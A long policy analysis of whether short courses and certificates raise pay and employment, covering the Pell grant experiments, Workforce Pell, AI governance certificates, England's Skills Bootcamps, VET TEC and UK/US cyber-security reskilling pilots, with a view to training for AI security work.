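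The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a credential can raise pay even if the course teaches nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to get. Suppose such a course costs $4,000 in fees and study time, and passing its exam raises later pay by $10,000 in total. A strong candidate with a 90% chance of passing can expect $9,000 in extra pay and will take the course. A weak candidate with a 20% chance can expect only $2,000 and will stay away. Almost everyone who holds the certificate is then strong, so employers have reason to pay holders more.

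If everyone who takes a course passes, weak candidates enrol too, and the certificate no longer separates them from strong ones. The Alan Turing Institute comes close to passing everyone, because it gives its certificate for finishing four online modules.

Even a lottery for course places can't separate the value of the skills taught from the value of the certificate, because the winners get both. Researchers have come closer by comparing people of nearly equal skill, only some of whom hold the credential. In 2000, John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett did this with the GED, a test that American high-school dropouts can take in place of a diploma. States set different pass marks, so the same low score could pass in one state and fail in another. Young white dropouts earned 10% to 19% more where their score was a pass, but minority dropouts had no measurable gain. In 2014, Damon Clark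 and Paco Martorell compared students who had narrowly passed or narrowly failed the exams required for a high-school diploma, and found almost no difference in later pay. So a credential can be worth a lot or very little as a signal, depending on who holds it and what else employers can see.

If a certificate only signals ability and teaches nothing, it changes who gets hired for AI oversight work but doesn't make them better at it. The signal could still help a testing institute notice an able outsider it would otherwise have rejected. But if employers mostly lack experienced people, identifying clever beginners solves only part of their problem. Signalling also weakens the case for public subsidy, because some of the holder's gain is another applicant's loss.

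### The Pell experiments

The best American evidence on short certificates comes from Pell grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. The old rules generally excluded people with a bachelor's degree and courses of less than 15 weeks. After the 2007–2009 recession, the US Department of Education tested relaxing each rule. *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* (Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes the design.

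Forty-six colleges volunteered and identified eligible students who had already applied for federal aid and shown interest in an approved course. A lottery gave each student a 60% chance of being offered a grant. One experiment was for graduates who wanted occupational training of up to a year, such as nursing. The other covered courses as short as eight weeks. These courses averaged about 11 weeks and mostly led to jobs in transport, health, security and mechanical repair.

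| Experiment | Students | Enrolled: offered a grant / control group | Completed: offered a grant / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, courses of up to a year | 414 | 78% / 52% | 52% / 36% |
| Very short courses | 2,270 | 66% / 52% | 47% / 38% |

The offer clearly got more people trained. Among graduates, it raised the completion rate by 28 percentage points for self-described dislocated workers and by 5 points for others. But in the short-course experiment, 47 of every 100 people offered a grant finished a course, and about 38 of those 47 would have finished one without the grant.

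That makes each additional certificate expensive. Grants for the short courses averaged about $1,300. If half of the people offered a grant used it, the government spent roughly $7,300 in grants for every extra person who finished a course.

A follow-up report with the same title (Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) looked at employment and pay. The offers did not increase either in the medium to long term, according to *Evaluation of the Pell Grant Experiments Under the Experimental Sites Initiative*, a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, which ran the study. The follow-up measured pay from the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021, on average 3.2 years after students should have finished (DeBaun and Woodhouse, 2024, *New Research*). The pandemic was disrupting work at the time, and the researchers could not tell whether the training would have had better results in a normal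 economy.

This result is weaker evidence about the value of a certificate than it seems. If each extra certificate in the short-course experiment had been worth $2,000 a year, the 9-point rise in completion would have raised average pay in the offered group by only $180 a year, or $45 a quarter. If quarterly pay had a standard deviation of $6,000, which is plausible for low-paid workers, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been about $260 a quarter, so the experiment could not have detected a gain of $45. A certificate would have had to be worth roughly $20,000 a year for the experiment to detect its effect on pay.

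The experiment is much better evidence about the policy. Offering small grants to people who were already interested in a short course did not noticeably raise the group's pay. DeBaun and Woodhouse point out that a national scheme might do better by attracting people who would never have thought of enrolling.

### Workforce Pell

Congress extended Pell grants to short courses anyway, creating Workforce Pell in a tax and spending act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The U.S. Department of Education published its final rule, *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), on 19 May 2026. The rule took effect on 20 July, but colleges could apply from 1 July, according to Federal Student Aid's *Effective Dates for Workforce Pell and Federal Pell Grant Ineligibility Provisions* (2026).

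A course must last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks and take 150 to 599 hours. It must have been running for a year, lead to a recognised credential and count towards a longer qualification. The state's governor must certify that it prepares people for jobs that are highly skilled, well paid or in demand. People with a bachelor's degree can get a grant, but people with a graduate degree cannot.

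The U.S. Department of Education's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sets two tests for a course's results. Each year, 70% of students must finish within one and a half times the normal length of the course, and 70% of those who finish must be employed in the second quarter after they leave. A course can pass both tests if only 49 of every 100 starters finish and have a job. The invented course in the first section would pass whether it had created ten extra jobs or none.

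The third test concerns pay:

value-added earnings = median pay of those who finished − 150% of the poverty line

A course's published tuition and fees must not exceed the difference between its grant recipients' median earnings and 150% of the poverty line for a single person. The median covers only recipients who are working and no longer studying, and the Department adjusts it for local prices. In 2024, 150% of the poverty line was $22,590, so a course that charged $3,600 would have needed a median of at least $26,190.

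The formula subtracts a fixed sum rather than what the students would have earned without the course, so despite its name it does not measure value added. A course that raised its students' pay from $12,000 a year to $22,000 would fail, while one whose students earned $40,000 both before and after would pass with fees of up to $17,410. The second case is more worrying for AI security, where many applicants would already have decent jobs. The test does protect students from paying a lot for a certificate that leads to very low pay, but the Department will not calculate the result until the 2030–31 award year.

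AEI's *Don't Write Off Workforce Pell Grants* (2024), a post from a conservative think tank, argues that the Pell experiments are a poor guide to the new grants because the experiments had no such standards. It argues that many ineffective courses would probably have failed the tests, and that good ones exist, such as Virginia's FastForward programme, which it credits with raising pay by an average of $4,000 a year. The tests should remove some of the worst courses, but completion and placement rates are the kind of early figures that failed to predict effects in the JTPA experiment.

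#### First take-up

The scheme has started slowly. When it opened, only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply, according to NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026). In early August the U.S. Department of Education approved the first course, a 14-week program in Iowa that trains emergency medical technicians. The North Carolina Community College System's *NCWorks Commission Approves 43 North Carolina Community College Programs* (2026) reports that the state approved 43 courses at 16 colleges a week later, but these still needed federal approval.

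ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026) gives the maximum grant as $1,260 for an eight-week course and $4,310 for a 14-week one. The courses then awaiting approval included some for IT support technicians. *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training* (Dey, 2026) reports that five Texas colleges had approval by mid-October. Their students could train as power-line workers, pharmacy technicians, phlebotomists (who take blood), welders, machinists, or heating and cooling technicians.

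The Department expects about 184,000 new recipients in 2027–28, at a cost of $315 million. None of the approved courses described in these accounts involves AI. The rules would make an AI security course awkward to fund. Per Scholas's 15-week course would be slightly too long, and the Valencia evaluation course has enough hours but would spread them over too many weeks. A new course would have to run for a year without grants, and by then some of its content could be out of date. Many people with the background for AI evaluation would be ineligible because they have a master's degree or a doctorate.

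### Certificates and degrees

According to the Department's own summary of earlier research, finishing a short certificate raises pay by $1,200 to $2,000 a year, though some studies found gains of $3,800 to $5,200. Longer courses tend to raise pay more. A 2014 study by the economists Christopher Jepsen, Kenneth Troske and Paul Coomes compared the pay of community-college students in Kentucky before and after college. Two-year degrees, and diplomas that took more than a year, raised pay by about $1,500 a quarter for men and more than $2,000 for women. Certificates, which took less than a year, raised it by a few hundred dollars a quarter. The gap is much smaller per week of study, and certificate holders can start earning sooner.

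Raw pay figures make certificates look far better than this. Adult students who entered certificate courses at public colleges in 2023–24 had earned a median of about $24,500 before they enrolled. Earlier students who finished such courses and were working a year later earned a median of about $41,800, adjusted for prices. The two groups are different people, and the second figure leaves out dropouts and the unemployed. If the true gain is around $2,000, most of the $17,300 gap must have other causes.

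Field makes a large difference to what people earn afterwards. The Department estimated what share of existing certificate programmes would pass the new earnings test:

| Field | Median pay of those who finished | Share that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Law and protective services | $55,451 | 95% |
| Business | $37,793 | 84% |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths | $43,766 | 70% |
| Skilled trades | $42,174 | 61% |
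| Health | $38,490 | 52% |
| Liberal arts and humanities | $29,156 | 45% |
| Consumer and public services | $20,035 | 4% |

These are upper estimates, since they leave out the shortest courses and include some that last more than a year. Criminal justice certificates do very well on this test, perhaps because many of the students are already police officers. Price matters too. For-profit colleges charge several times as much as public colleges, and only 14% of their programmes would pass, compared with 84% at public colleges.

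The government's return depends on whether the usual estimates hold. At a 12% tax rate, someone who earns an extra $2,000 a year pays $240 more in tax each year, so the government would take about seven years to recover the average expected grant of $1,710. Recovery would take far longer if most recipients would have taken the course anyway.

College certificates are only part of the market. In 2025 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, compared the careers of people holding any of about 23,000 non-degree credentials with those of similar workers without them. Only about 12% of the credentials brought holders significant pay gains they would not otherwise have had. People who earn credentials are probably more ambitious than the workers they were matched with, which would tend to inflate the estimated gains.

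### The AI certificates on sale

Several professional bodies now sell certificates in AI governance, security and auditing. The best known are short and rely on written exams. The fees below are approximate 2025 prices for non-members.

| Certificate | Who can get it | Preparation | Exam | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP | Anyone | Self-study or an optional course of about two days | 100 multiple-choice questions in just under 3 hours | $800 for the exam |
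| Advanced in AI Security Management, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers | Holders of an established security certificate, CISM or CISSP | Self-study or an optional review course | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | $600 for the exam |
| Advanced in AI Audit, also from ISACA | Holders of certain auditing or accounting qualifications | Self-study or an optional review course | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | $600 for the exam |
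| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor, from several training firms | Anyone can take the course, but full certification usually requires audit experience | Usually five days | Written or multiple-choice, often on the last day | From about $1,000 to several thousand, usually including the exam |

None of these exams requires candidates to test a model. A multiple-choice exam can test whether someone knows what data poisoning is or which law applies to a system, but not whether they would notice that a badly chosen token limit had ruined an experiment. An AI model could also answer most of these questions, so the knowledge they cover is becoming less scarce.

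ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews, and the auditor checks that these exist and that staff follow them. A company could meet the standard and still release a dangerous model. But the skills suit the audits of company safety promises that Illinois now requires, and five days of training might be enough to prepare an experienced auditor from another industry, though not a beginner.

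ISACA's AI security certificate is a stronger signal than its 2.5-hour exam suggests, because applicants must already hold a CISM or CISSP, each of which normally requires about five years of work in security. But an employer could learn about that experience from the older certificate. The new one adds evidence of interest in AI and some knowledge of AI risks, which a well-designed interview could also check.

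The AI Security Institute's advert did not ask for any certificate, but it was for one management post. Firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 have more reason to want a lead auditor certificate, since they must show clients that their auditors are competent. For a job testing advanced models, published evaluations or working test code would be much stronger evidence of ability than a certificate.

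No one knows whether any of these certificates predicts good work. ISACA launched both of its AI certificates in 2025, so no holder has had one for as long as the Pell researchers waited to measure pay. Professional bodies usually design an exam by asking practitioners which tasks the job involves. This helps make the questions relevant but doesn't show that people with higher scores do the job better.

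An exam body could check fairly cheaply whether its exam is a useful signal by giving several hundred candidates the planted-fault test suggested in the first section and seeing whether those with higher marks find more faults. To learn whether preparing for the exam teaches candidates anything, it would also need to test them before they start studying and compare their improvement with that of people on a waiting list. A government that plans to recognise or subsidise AI certificates could make such a trial a condition.

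## Two large programmes of short technology courses

England's Skills Bootcamps and VET TEC, an American pilot for military veterans, are closer than college certificates to what a government AI course would look like. Both taught programming, data skills and other technical work, usually in less than four months. Both also used payment by results, in which the government held back part of each provider's fee until the student finished and found work. A provider loses money if its students don't get jobs, so it has a reason to teach useful skills and help with the job search. Payment by results also produces plenty of data on completion and employment, since providers have to document both to get paid.

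### England's Skills Bootcamps

The Department for Education launched Skills Bootcamps in 2020 to train adults for fields that were short of workers, including software, construction, engineering and lorry driving. Courses last up to 16 weeks and are open to people aged 19 or over, with or without a job. They are free to the learner, though a company that sends its own staff pays 10% to 30% of the cost, depending on its size. Providers must involve employers in designing the courses and offer most learners a job interview at the end.

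| Year (April to March) | Starts | Completed | Positive outcome, share of starters | Positive outcome, share of completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | About 18,000 | 62% | 36% | 58% |
| 2022–23 | 42,340 | 65% | 37% | 56% |
| 2023–24 | 60,410 | 71% | 47% | 66% |

The figures for the first two years come from CFE Research's *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps 2022–23 (Wave 3) Completions and Outcomes Report* (2025), which the Department for Education commissioned. Those for 2023–24 come from the Department's *Skills bootcamps starts, completions and outcomes*. Chowen's *First look at skills bootcamp outcomes* reported that 54% of people who completed the earliest courses, which ran from September 2020 to March 2021, got a new or better job, but the data were patchy.

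No newer figures seem to have been released. When an MP asked about the scheme in August 2026, the minister's answer the following month still pointed to the 2023–24 figures (UK Parliament, *Basic Skills*, 2026). To judge whether its courses work in the current job market, the government is relying on data about people who started at least two and a half years ago.

The share of starters with a positive outcome rose by ten points in 2023–24, but roughly half of that gain came from a shift towards trades such as construction and lorry driving. Digital courses, which have some of the worst results, fell from 60% of starts in 2022–23 to 40% a year later. With the old mix of subjects, the share with a positive outcome would have risen from 37% to about 42%. This estimate is approximate because the two reports group courses slightly differently.

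Here are the 2023–24 results for every subject with more than 1,000 starts:

| Subject | Starts | Completed | Positive outcome, share of starters | Positive outcome, share of completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | 24,200 | 65% | 31% | 47% |
| Retail and commercial, including lorry driving | 11,200 | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| Engineering and manufacturing | 8,620 | 78% | 60% | 77% |
| Construction | 6,820 | 83% | 69% | 83% |
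| Business, administration and law | 3,710 | 72% | 46% | 63% |
| Science and mathematics (mostly data skills) | 1,410 | 71% | 27% | 38% |
| Health and care | 1,200 | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Arts and media | 1,190 | 77% | 44% | 57% |

Digital courses had the lowest completion rate of any subject, but the bigger problem was that more than half of the people who finished one had no positive outcome. A newly licensed lorry driver can do the jobs employers advertise, whereas someone with 16 weeks of programming training competes with computer science graduates. Some learners told CFE Research that there were too few vacancies for beginners, and others said the course was too short to master the skills.

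Part of the gap between subjects reflects who takes the courses. In 2022–23, according to CFE Research, 30% of unemployed people who took a construction course had a positive outcome, compared with 24% in digital courses. The gap was much wider among people with jobs. In construction, 79% of those working full time had a positive outcome, compared with 28% of employed people in digital courses. Much of construction's lead therefore came from people who already had work.

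### What counted as a result

A positive outcome can be a new job (including a part-time or temporary one), an apprenticeship, a new role or extra responsibilities with the same employer, or new business for someone self-employed. Providers had to show that a new job used the skills they had taught. The official statistics come from learner records and data that the providers submitted themselves.

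The definition of a positive outcome is loosest for people whose employer sent them. In 2022–23, 78% of learners whose employer paid part of their fee had a positive outcome, compared with 31% of other learners. A supervisor could produce a positive outcome by giving an employee one new duty, and might have done so without the course.

A positive outcome does not always mean better pay either. CFE Research quotes an optometrist who gave up a £72,000 salary for a £34,000 job in technology and was pleased with the change. In its survey, the share of participants who supervised other people fell from 33% before the course to 18% after it, because career changers tend to start again in junior jobs. AI oversight has few such jobs.

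"Completed" also has an unusual meaning. Since 2021–22, learners have had to finish the training and any assessments, and also either receive an interview offer or confirm in writing how they would use their new skills. In 2022–23, 65% of starters met that definition, 19% dropped out and 16% did neither. Some of that 16% had probably attended the whole course without getting an interview. The survey supports this, since only 17% of respondents said they had not completed, while official records listed 42% of the same people as non-completers. As many as 81% of starters may therefore have stayed to the end of the teaching.

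#### Payment by stages

In 2022–23 a provider received 45% of its fee when a learner started, 35% on completion and 20% for a positive outcome. FE Week's *Bootcamp job interviews treated as tick box exercise third year participants say* puts the average cost in London at £3,591 per learner. At that price, a provider would have earned about £1,600 for a learner who dropped out, £2,900 for one who completed but did not find a job, and the full £3,591 for one who got a job.

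Because there were fewer results to pay for, the government spent only £82 million of the £150 million it had set aside for the year, even though providers recruited 6,340 more learners than planned. That is about £1,900 per starter and £5,300 per positive outcome, before allowing for outcomes that would have happened anyway.

Mellor's *DfE boosted early bootcamp payments after provider complaints* reports that the Department increased the up-front share of the fee for 2022–23 after providers complained of teaching "for free". The change made it easier for small providers to pay their tutors, but left only a fifth of the fee dependent on whether learners got jobs. Contracts set a target of a positive outcome for 75% of learners who completed with an interview offer. Among all completers, 56% had a positive outcome.

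The interview was the scheme's most distinctive promise, and for learners entitled to one, providers needed evidence of an offer before they could claim the completion payment. CFE Research found that only 20% of survey respondents said they had been offered an interview, and another 4% had one scheduled. Some offers may have come later, and the rules exempted self-employed people and those sent by their employer, but 24% is still far below the 58% of respondents recorded as having completed.

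Some learners suspected that the interviews were not for real jobs. Only 10% of learners who found work said the guaranteed interview had helped at all. The Department checked a random sample of claims and took back money for interviews that were unsuitable or had not happened. But a provider that needs an interview to get paid has a reason to arrange one even if the employer is unlikely to hire.

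### Who got a place

Paying providers when learners find jobs encourages them to choose people who would find jobs easily even without a course. FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, reports that strict targets led some providers in 2021–22 to concentrate on learners who were already "job ready". That year, 29% of starters had an honours degree or equivalent, compared with 22% of applicants, according to FE Week's *Skills bootcamps*. Selection by providers may explain this difference, but better-educated applicants may also have been more likely to take up a place.

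The share with degrees seems to have fallen as the scheme expanded. In 2022–23, 27% of starters whose education was recorded had a qualification above A-level standard, which includes degrees. Digital courses probably still drew more graduates than lorry driving courses. People with higher qualifications were more likely to complete a digital course (67% against 60%).

#### Comparison with people who did not start

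CFE Research also surveyed people who had applied for a 2022–23 bootcamp but never started one. They had done worse since applying:

| Change reported | Participants | Applicants who did not start |
|---|---|---|
| Different job title | 60% | 33% |
| Higher income | 51% | 33% |
| Longer working hours | 36% | 23% |
| Better job benefits | 30% | 21% |

These gaps are too large to take at face value. A 27-point difference in the share of people changing job is several times the average employment effect economists have found for job training in general, although the two measures are not identical. CFE Research sent the survey to 9,873 people who had not started a course, and only 289 gave usable answers. The participants had answered an earlier survey, so they were unusually willing to stay in touch. Of these participants, 60% had qualifications above A-level standard, more than twice the share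 in the official records.

More importantly, nobody allocated places by lottery, so providers may have rejected weaker applicants, who would have done worse anyway. The training could still have caused some of the difference. Among participants who had started a new role, 51% agreed that they could only have got it because of the bootcamp, while 35% disagreed. But trainees in the JTPA experiment were poor judges of what their programme had done for them, and these participants may be no better.

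CFE Research wrote in 2025 that the London School of Economics was evaluating the programme's impact with official data and a control group, but no results appear to be public yet. The evaluation will have to account for the education gap and for applicants who found training elsewhere. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Employment Data Lab Analysis* judged such a study infeasible for Generation, a charity that runs technology bootcamps in several British cities.

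The government has since cut the scheme. FE Week's *Only construction bootcamps extended as scheme dismantled* reports that national contracts for 2022 to 2025 were worth more than half a billion pounds, and that ministers extended only the construction courses. Local areas now run the other courses. *Facing a downhill march for bootcamp funding* (Mellor, 2026) reports that their allocations fell from £251 million to £112 million in April 2026, although the government said its total spending on short courses might rise. Local areas must decide which bootcamps to keep without knowing which ones changed participants' careers.

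### VET TEC

Congress created the American pilot in a 2017 law on veterans' education, and it ran from April 2019 to April 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for courses in programming, software, media applications, data processing and information science. Veterans also received a housing allowance while they studied. Most of what is known about the results comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Veterans Employment* (2025) gives the final figures:

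| Stage | Number | Share of enrolments |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 20,326 | 100% |
| Completions | 16,416 | 81% |
| Reports of a relevant job | 7,302 | 36% |

VET TEC's completion rate of 81% is much higher than the official rate for England's digital courses. But VA, unlike England, did not require an interview offer for a course to count as completed, and about the same share of English learners may have stayed to the end. The share of starters who found relevant work was also similar, at 36% for VET TEC and 31% for English digital courses in 2023–24.

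VA had spent $261.6 million by December 2024, or about $12,900 per enrolment and $35,800 per reported job. Nobody knows how many of the veterans who reported jobs would have found similar ones without the course. If half would have, each extra job cost about $71,600. The typical veteran who reported a job earned $58,240 a year, but GAO's figures don't include what these veterans earned before training or what they would have earned without it.

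#### How VA counted jobs

VA counted veterans as employed if they found a job in their field of study, were promoted in that field, or became self-employed using their new skills. Veterans had to report this on a form, which their training provider also signed and usually submitted. VA counted anyone without a form as not having a job, so the total is probably too low. Three providers told GAO about graduates who had found work and never reported it.

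VA's own employment rate had a flaw with the opposite effect, as GAO pointed out in its 2022 report. VA divided the number of all graduates with jobs by the number who had finished at least 180 days earlier. Suppose 100 people finished at least 180 days ago and 44 of them have jobs, while another 30 finished more recently and 10 of them have jobs. VA's method would count 54 jobs among 100 people, or 54%, but the true rate is 44% for the earlier group and 42% for everyone. The larger the share of recent graduates in a programme, the more this method overstates its employment rate. GAO recommended a standard calculation, but VA had still not adopted one in February 2025.

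The 2022 report also found that VA had produced three different versions of the pilot's aims. By 2025 VA had settled on four aims and measured two of them. It had tracked whether veterans found work, but had not assessed whether its checks on providers were adequate or how to protect students and taxpayers from bad providers. It had also dropped a planned scorecard for comparing providers and had never written an evaluation plan. VA blamed a shortage of staff. The specialist team that designed the pilot had disbanded in 2022, and the officials who took over had other work and didn't tell senior managers that they needed help.

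#### Incentives in the fee

VA paid a quarter of the tuition after a veteran attended the first day, another quarter on completion, and the remaining half once the veteran found relevant work within 180 days. This put far more of the fee at risk than England's scheme did. Providers could also apply for "preferred" status, which meant promising to refund the whole fee for any graduate who didn't find work in time. In return, VA lifted its limits on what they could charge and on the share of students with public or school funding. For a course that cost $16,000, the rules worked out like this:

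| What happened to the student | Ordinary provider kept | Preferred provider kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out or failed | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Graduated but found no relevant job in time | $8,000 | $0 |
| Graduated and found a relevant job in time | $16,000 | $16,000 |

The refund is a weaker guarantee of quality than it looks, because a preferred provider lost money by graduating a student who was unlikely to find work and would do better if that student failed. The results are consistent with this incentive. GAO reports that 52% of completions at preferred providers led to a job, compared with 41% elsewhere, but that preferred providers had a lower completion rate, 65% against 76%. About 34% of students who started at preferred providers therefore got jobs, compared with 31% at the others, so most of the preferred providers' advantage disappears.

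That calculation is rough, because both completion rates are below the overall 81% and GAO doesn't explain why. Preferred providers might also have run harder courses. Some veterans complained about how providers decided who passed. Two said their school dismissed VET TEC students who failed the final exam but let other students in the same class continue, and others accused a provider of failing veterans on purpose so they would enrol again with other benefits. GAO did not investigate these claims, and the 115 people who commented on VET TEC were fewer than 1% of those who enrolled.

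Half of the fee also depends on a form reporting that the graduate found work, which gives providers a reason to falsify it, so paying by results saves money only if someone checks the results. One person connected with a provider pleaded guilty to wire fraud after prosecutors alleged fake job offers and forged signatures, and VA removed two training sites that had reported graduates as self-employed when VA couldn't confirm it. GAO identified a further $28.4 million in payments to preferred providers that VA might be entitled to reclaim because the graduates had not found suitable work. VA had no written procedure for identifying such cases.

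The pilot's employment rate fell over time. VA had not studied why, but suggested that later students had less technical experience, that more of them chose difficult courses, and that technology companies had been laying people off. All three explanations are plausible, and an AI course could face similar problems if it expanded quickly. The last VET TEC students enrolled in March 2024, before AI models could do much of the work that companies used to give junior programmers, so the same courses might do worse now.

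#### The new version

Congress authorised a successor, VET TEC 2.0, in January 2025. It will run until September 2027 and pay for up to 4,000 students a year. Applications are open. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VET TEC 2.0 (high-tech program)* lists the same five fields of study as the pilot. Courses can now last from 6 to 28 weeks.

The Department of Veterans Affairs slide deck *Veteran Employment through Technology Education Courses (VET TEC 2.0) program* (2026) sets out the new payment rules. The first two payments are unchanged, but to collect the last half of the fee, a provider must now show that the graduate found a job in the field within 180 days and kept it for another 180 days, or for a year if the provider hired the graduate. This is a better test because it makes brief or invented jobs much less profitable.

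However, the provider can also collect the last half if the graduate enrols in another course in the same field. A student could therefore go from one short course to another, and the first provider would be paid in full before the student had found any work. Full payment may make sense when a veteran goes on to a degree, but a count of successful outcomes should list further study separately from jobs.

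Under the new rules, VA also tells providers to choose students carefully, because payment depends on results, and lets them reject anyone they don't expect to find work or continue studying. A provider can become preferred by showing that 70% of its graduates found full-time jobs in the field within 180 days, or by offering the refund. The 70% route rewards providers for choosing applicants who are already employable, as the English targets did. A provider that followed VA's advice could therefore report excellent results even if its training had no effect.

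The entry rules are another obstacle for AI security. A provider must have taught its course successfully for at least a year, and if any of the teaching is online, it must also have been approved under VA's main education scheme for five years. These rules keep out untested schools, and probably most organisations that specialise in AI safety.

### The comparisons nobody made

VA had a good chance to measure the pilot's effect. It approved 98,238 applications for about 20,000 places, and four times it ran out of money for the year, which stopped new veterans from enrolling. People who were ready to start just before the money ran out should have been very similar to those who were ready just after. Comparing the two groups' later pay in tax records would have shown roughly what the course added, although some of those who missed out could have enrolled when funding returned. But VA did not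 record how many people it had turned away for lack of money.

In England, a lottery would have been simple to run wherever a course had more suitable applicants than places. Providers could still have screened applicants first, as Per Scholas did, and then drawn names. A lottery would have cost little compared with the fees, and the Department could have used tax records to follow both those who won places and those who didn't, instead of relying on a survey that 97% of the unsuccessful applicants didn't answer.

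In both countries, between about two-thirds and four-fifths of people finished their course, depending on the definition of completion. About a third of those who started a technology course later reported a relevant job or, in England, some progress in the one they had. A government planning a similar course in AI security could reasonably budget for completion rates between about two-thirds and four-fifths. It could not assume that the course would change a third of participants' careers, because neither programme has measured how many people would have had the same result without it.

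## Short government courses for cyber-security jobs

AI security engineering is mostly ordinary computer security, so the nearest public precedents for a course in it are those that Britain and the United States have run to move people from other occupations into cyber security. Such a course adds a worker only if the student learns the material (which an exam can show), employers consider the student good enough for a beginner's job, and an employer with a vacancy makes an offer on terms the student can accept. The courses below mostly succeeded at teaching the material but lost people at the two later stages.

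| Course | Applied | Took part | Learned the material | In a cyber-security job soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upskill in Cyber (UK, 2022) | 1,876 | 217 | 149 had passed both exams | 39 |
| Immediate Impact Fund (UK, 2018–19) | 878 | 478 | 262 had finished | 44, including internships and work placements |
| Reskilling Academy, first class (US, 2019) | More than 1,500 | About 30 | Most passed two exams | None by January 2020 |
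| Reskilling Academy, second class (US, 2019) | 600 | 20 | 19 finished | About 4 |

### Upskill in Cyber

In 2022 the British government hired SANS, an American security training company, to find people with a talent for cyber security and spend ten weeks preparing them for a first job in the field. Students took two online courses, one on the foundations of computing and security and a harder one on security essentials. Each ended with an exam for an industry-recognised certificate. SANS also offered mentoring, help with CVs and a virtual careers fair, and the plan was for everyone who finished to get a job interview.

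Applicants sat a two-hour test of 50 questions, half on skills and half on aptitude. According to Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics' *Upskill in Cyber Pilot Evaluation* (2023), SANS accepted people who scored more than 64% both on aptitude and overall, and judged borderline cases individually. It found 581 suitable candidates and offered places to 223. Low scores accounted for 78% of rejections, and another 20%, about 330 cases, were because the course was full. SANS also turned away a few people who already had security jobs or certificates, which should have slightly reduced the number of trainees who would have found security work without the course.

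The government wanted the pilot to make the profession more diverse, but the selection worked against that. Ethnic minorities made up about 56% of applicants but 27% of students. About 6% of ethnic-minority applicants got a place, against 19% of white applicants. The students also had some computing knowledge already, which they rated before the course at 2.2 on a scale where 2 means intermediate and 3 advanced.

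By 14 November 2022, about two months after the scheduled end, 149 of the 217 students had passed both exams and 40 had passed the first and were waiting to take the second. Another 26 had withdrawn or paused. These are good results for a demanding course that most people fitted around a job, and the exams are the best evidence that students learned something.

The evaluators measured learning by asking students to rate themselves before and after the course. Among the 103 who answered both times, the average rating for cyber-security knowledge and skills rose from 1.8 to 2.7 out of 3, and the share who called themselves advanced rose from 12% to 73%. Ten weeks is too short to become advanced in cyber security, so the ratings probably reflect confidence as much as skill. The evaluators also left out people who had withdrawn or paused, who would presumably have given lower ratings.

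At the same date, 39 students had a job in cyber security, or 18% of those who started, and a further 58 were waiting to hear about interviews. The number with jobs must have grown after that. Only eight of the students who had found work rated how much credit the programme deserved, and they gave it 8.5 out of 10 on average. None of the five employers the evaluators interviewed had hired a student by then.

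### What a proper impact study would need

Nobody knows how many of the 39 would have got into cyber security anyway. Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics wrote a long annex on how to find out, which is worth following because anyone evaluating a government AI course would face the same choices.

They ruled out a lottery because SANS chose students by their test scores. They preferred to compare applicants just above and just below the pass mark, a method called regression discontinuity that Clark and Martorell used for school exams. An applicant who scored 65 is much like one who scored 63, but only the first is likely to have got a place, so a jump in later outcomes at the pass mark would show the effect of the course. The method would work less neatly here because SANS also judged borderline applicants on other things, such as motivation and experience.

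It also needs many people near the pass mark. The evaluators planned to pool the pilot with a second round of the course, which would give them about 94 students within 12 points of the mark. Only 6% of rejected applicants had answered the pilot's follow-up survey, so the evaluators expected 21 answers from rejected applicants in that range. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's results vary) would take 48 such answers, which was possible if more people replied. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take 1,232, more than three times the expected number of rejected applicants in that range.

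The effect on jobs could easily be that small. If 18% of students found cyber-security jobs and 8% of similar people would have done so without the course, the effect would be roughly 0.3 on this scale. Including applicants with every score would reduce the number of answers needed to 157, but the result would then depend on correctly guessing how scores relate to later success.

The second option was to compare students with all the rejected applicants, giving more weight to those who resembled the students in age, sex, ethnicity, region, education, employment and their answers before the course. A placebo test like Imbens and Xu's would be a sensible check, but it needs several years of earnings data from before the course, which the evaluators did not plan to collect. Their planned outcomes were all survey answers about knowledge, interest and confidence, so the study would not have measured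 the effect on jobs or pay. They did recommend a separate survey of students 6 to 12 months after the course.

The evaluators gave up on a lottery too easily. SANS could have drawn names from its 581 suitable candidates, leaving a control group of about 360. If nearly everyone had answered a follow-up, a 10-point effect on the share of people in cyber-security jobs would have been more than three times its standard error. A lottery would have meant turning away some of the highest scorers. Even without one, the 330 or so people who applied after the course had filled up would make a much better comparison group than those who failed the test, though they may have differed in how promptly they applied. The annex mentions these late applicants mostly as a complication.

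### The Immediate Impact Fund

Four years earlier, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had tried a looser approach. It gave seven organisations between £20,000 and £70,000 each to prepare people for entry-level security jobs within six months, with a focus on women and neurodiverse people, such as those with autism. The consultancy RSM evaluated the pilot for DCMS in *Evaluation of the Cyber Skills Immediate Impact Fund Pilot* (2020), using figures up to May 2019.

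| Project | Intended for | Took part | Finished | Placed in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA | People with some IT experience | 30 | 27 | 12 |
| Integrate Agency | Lone parents in south London | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| UK Cyber Security Forum | Neurodiverse people | 37 | 23 | 20 |
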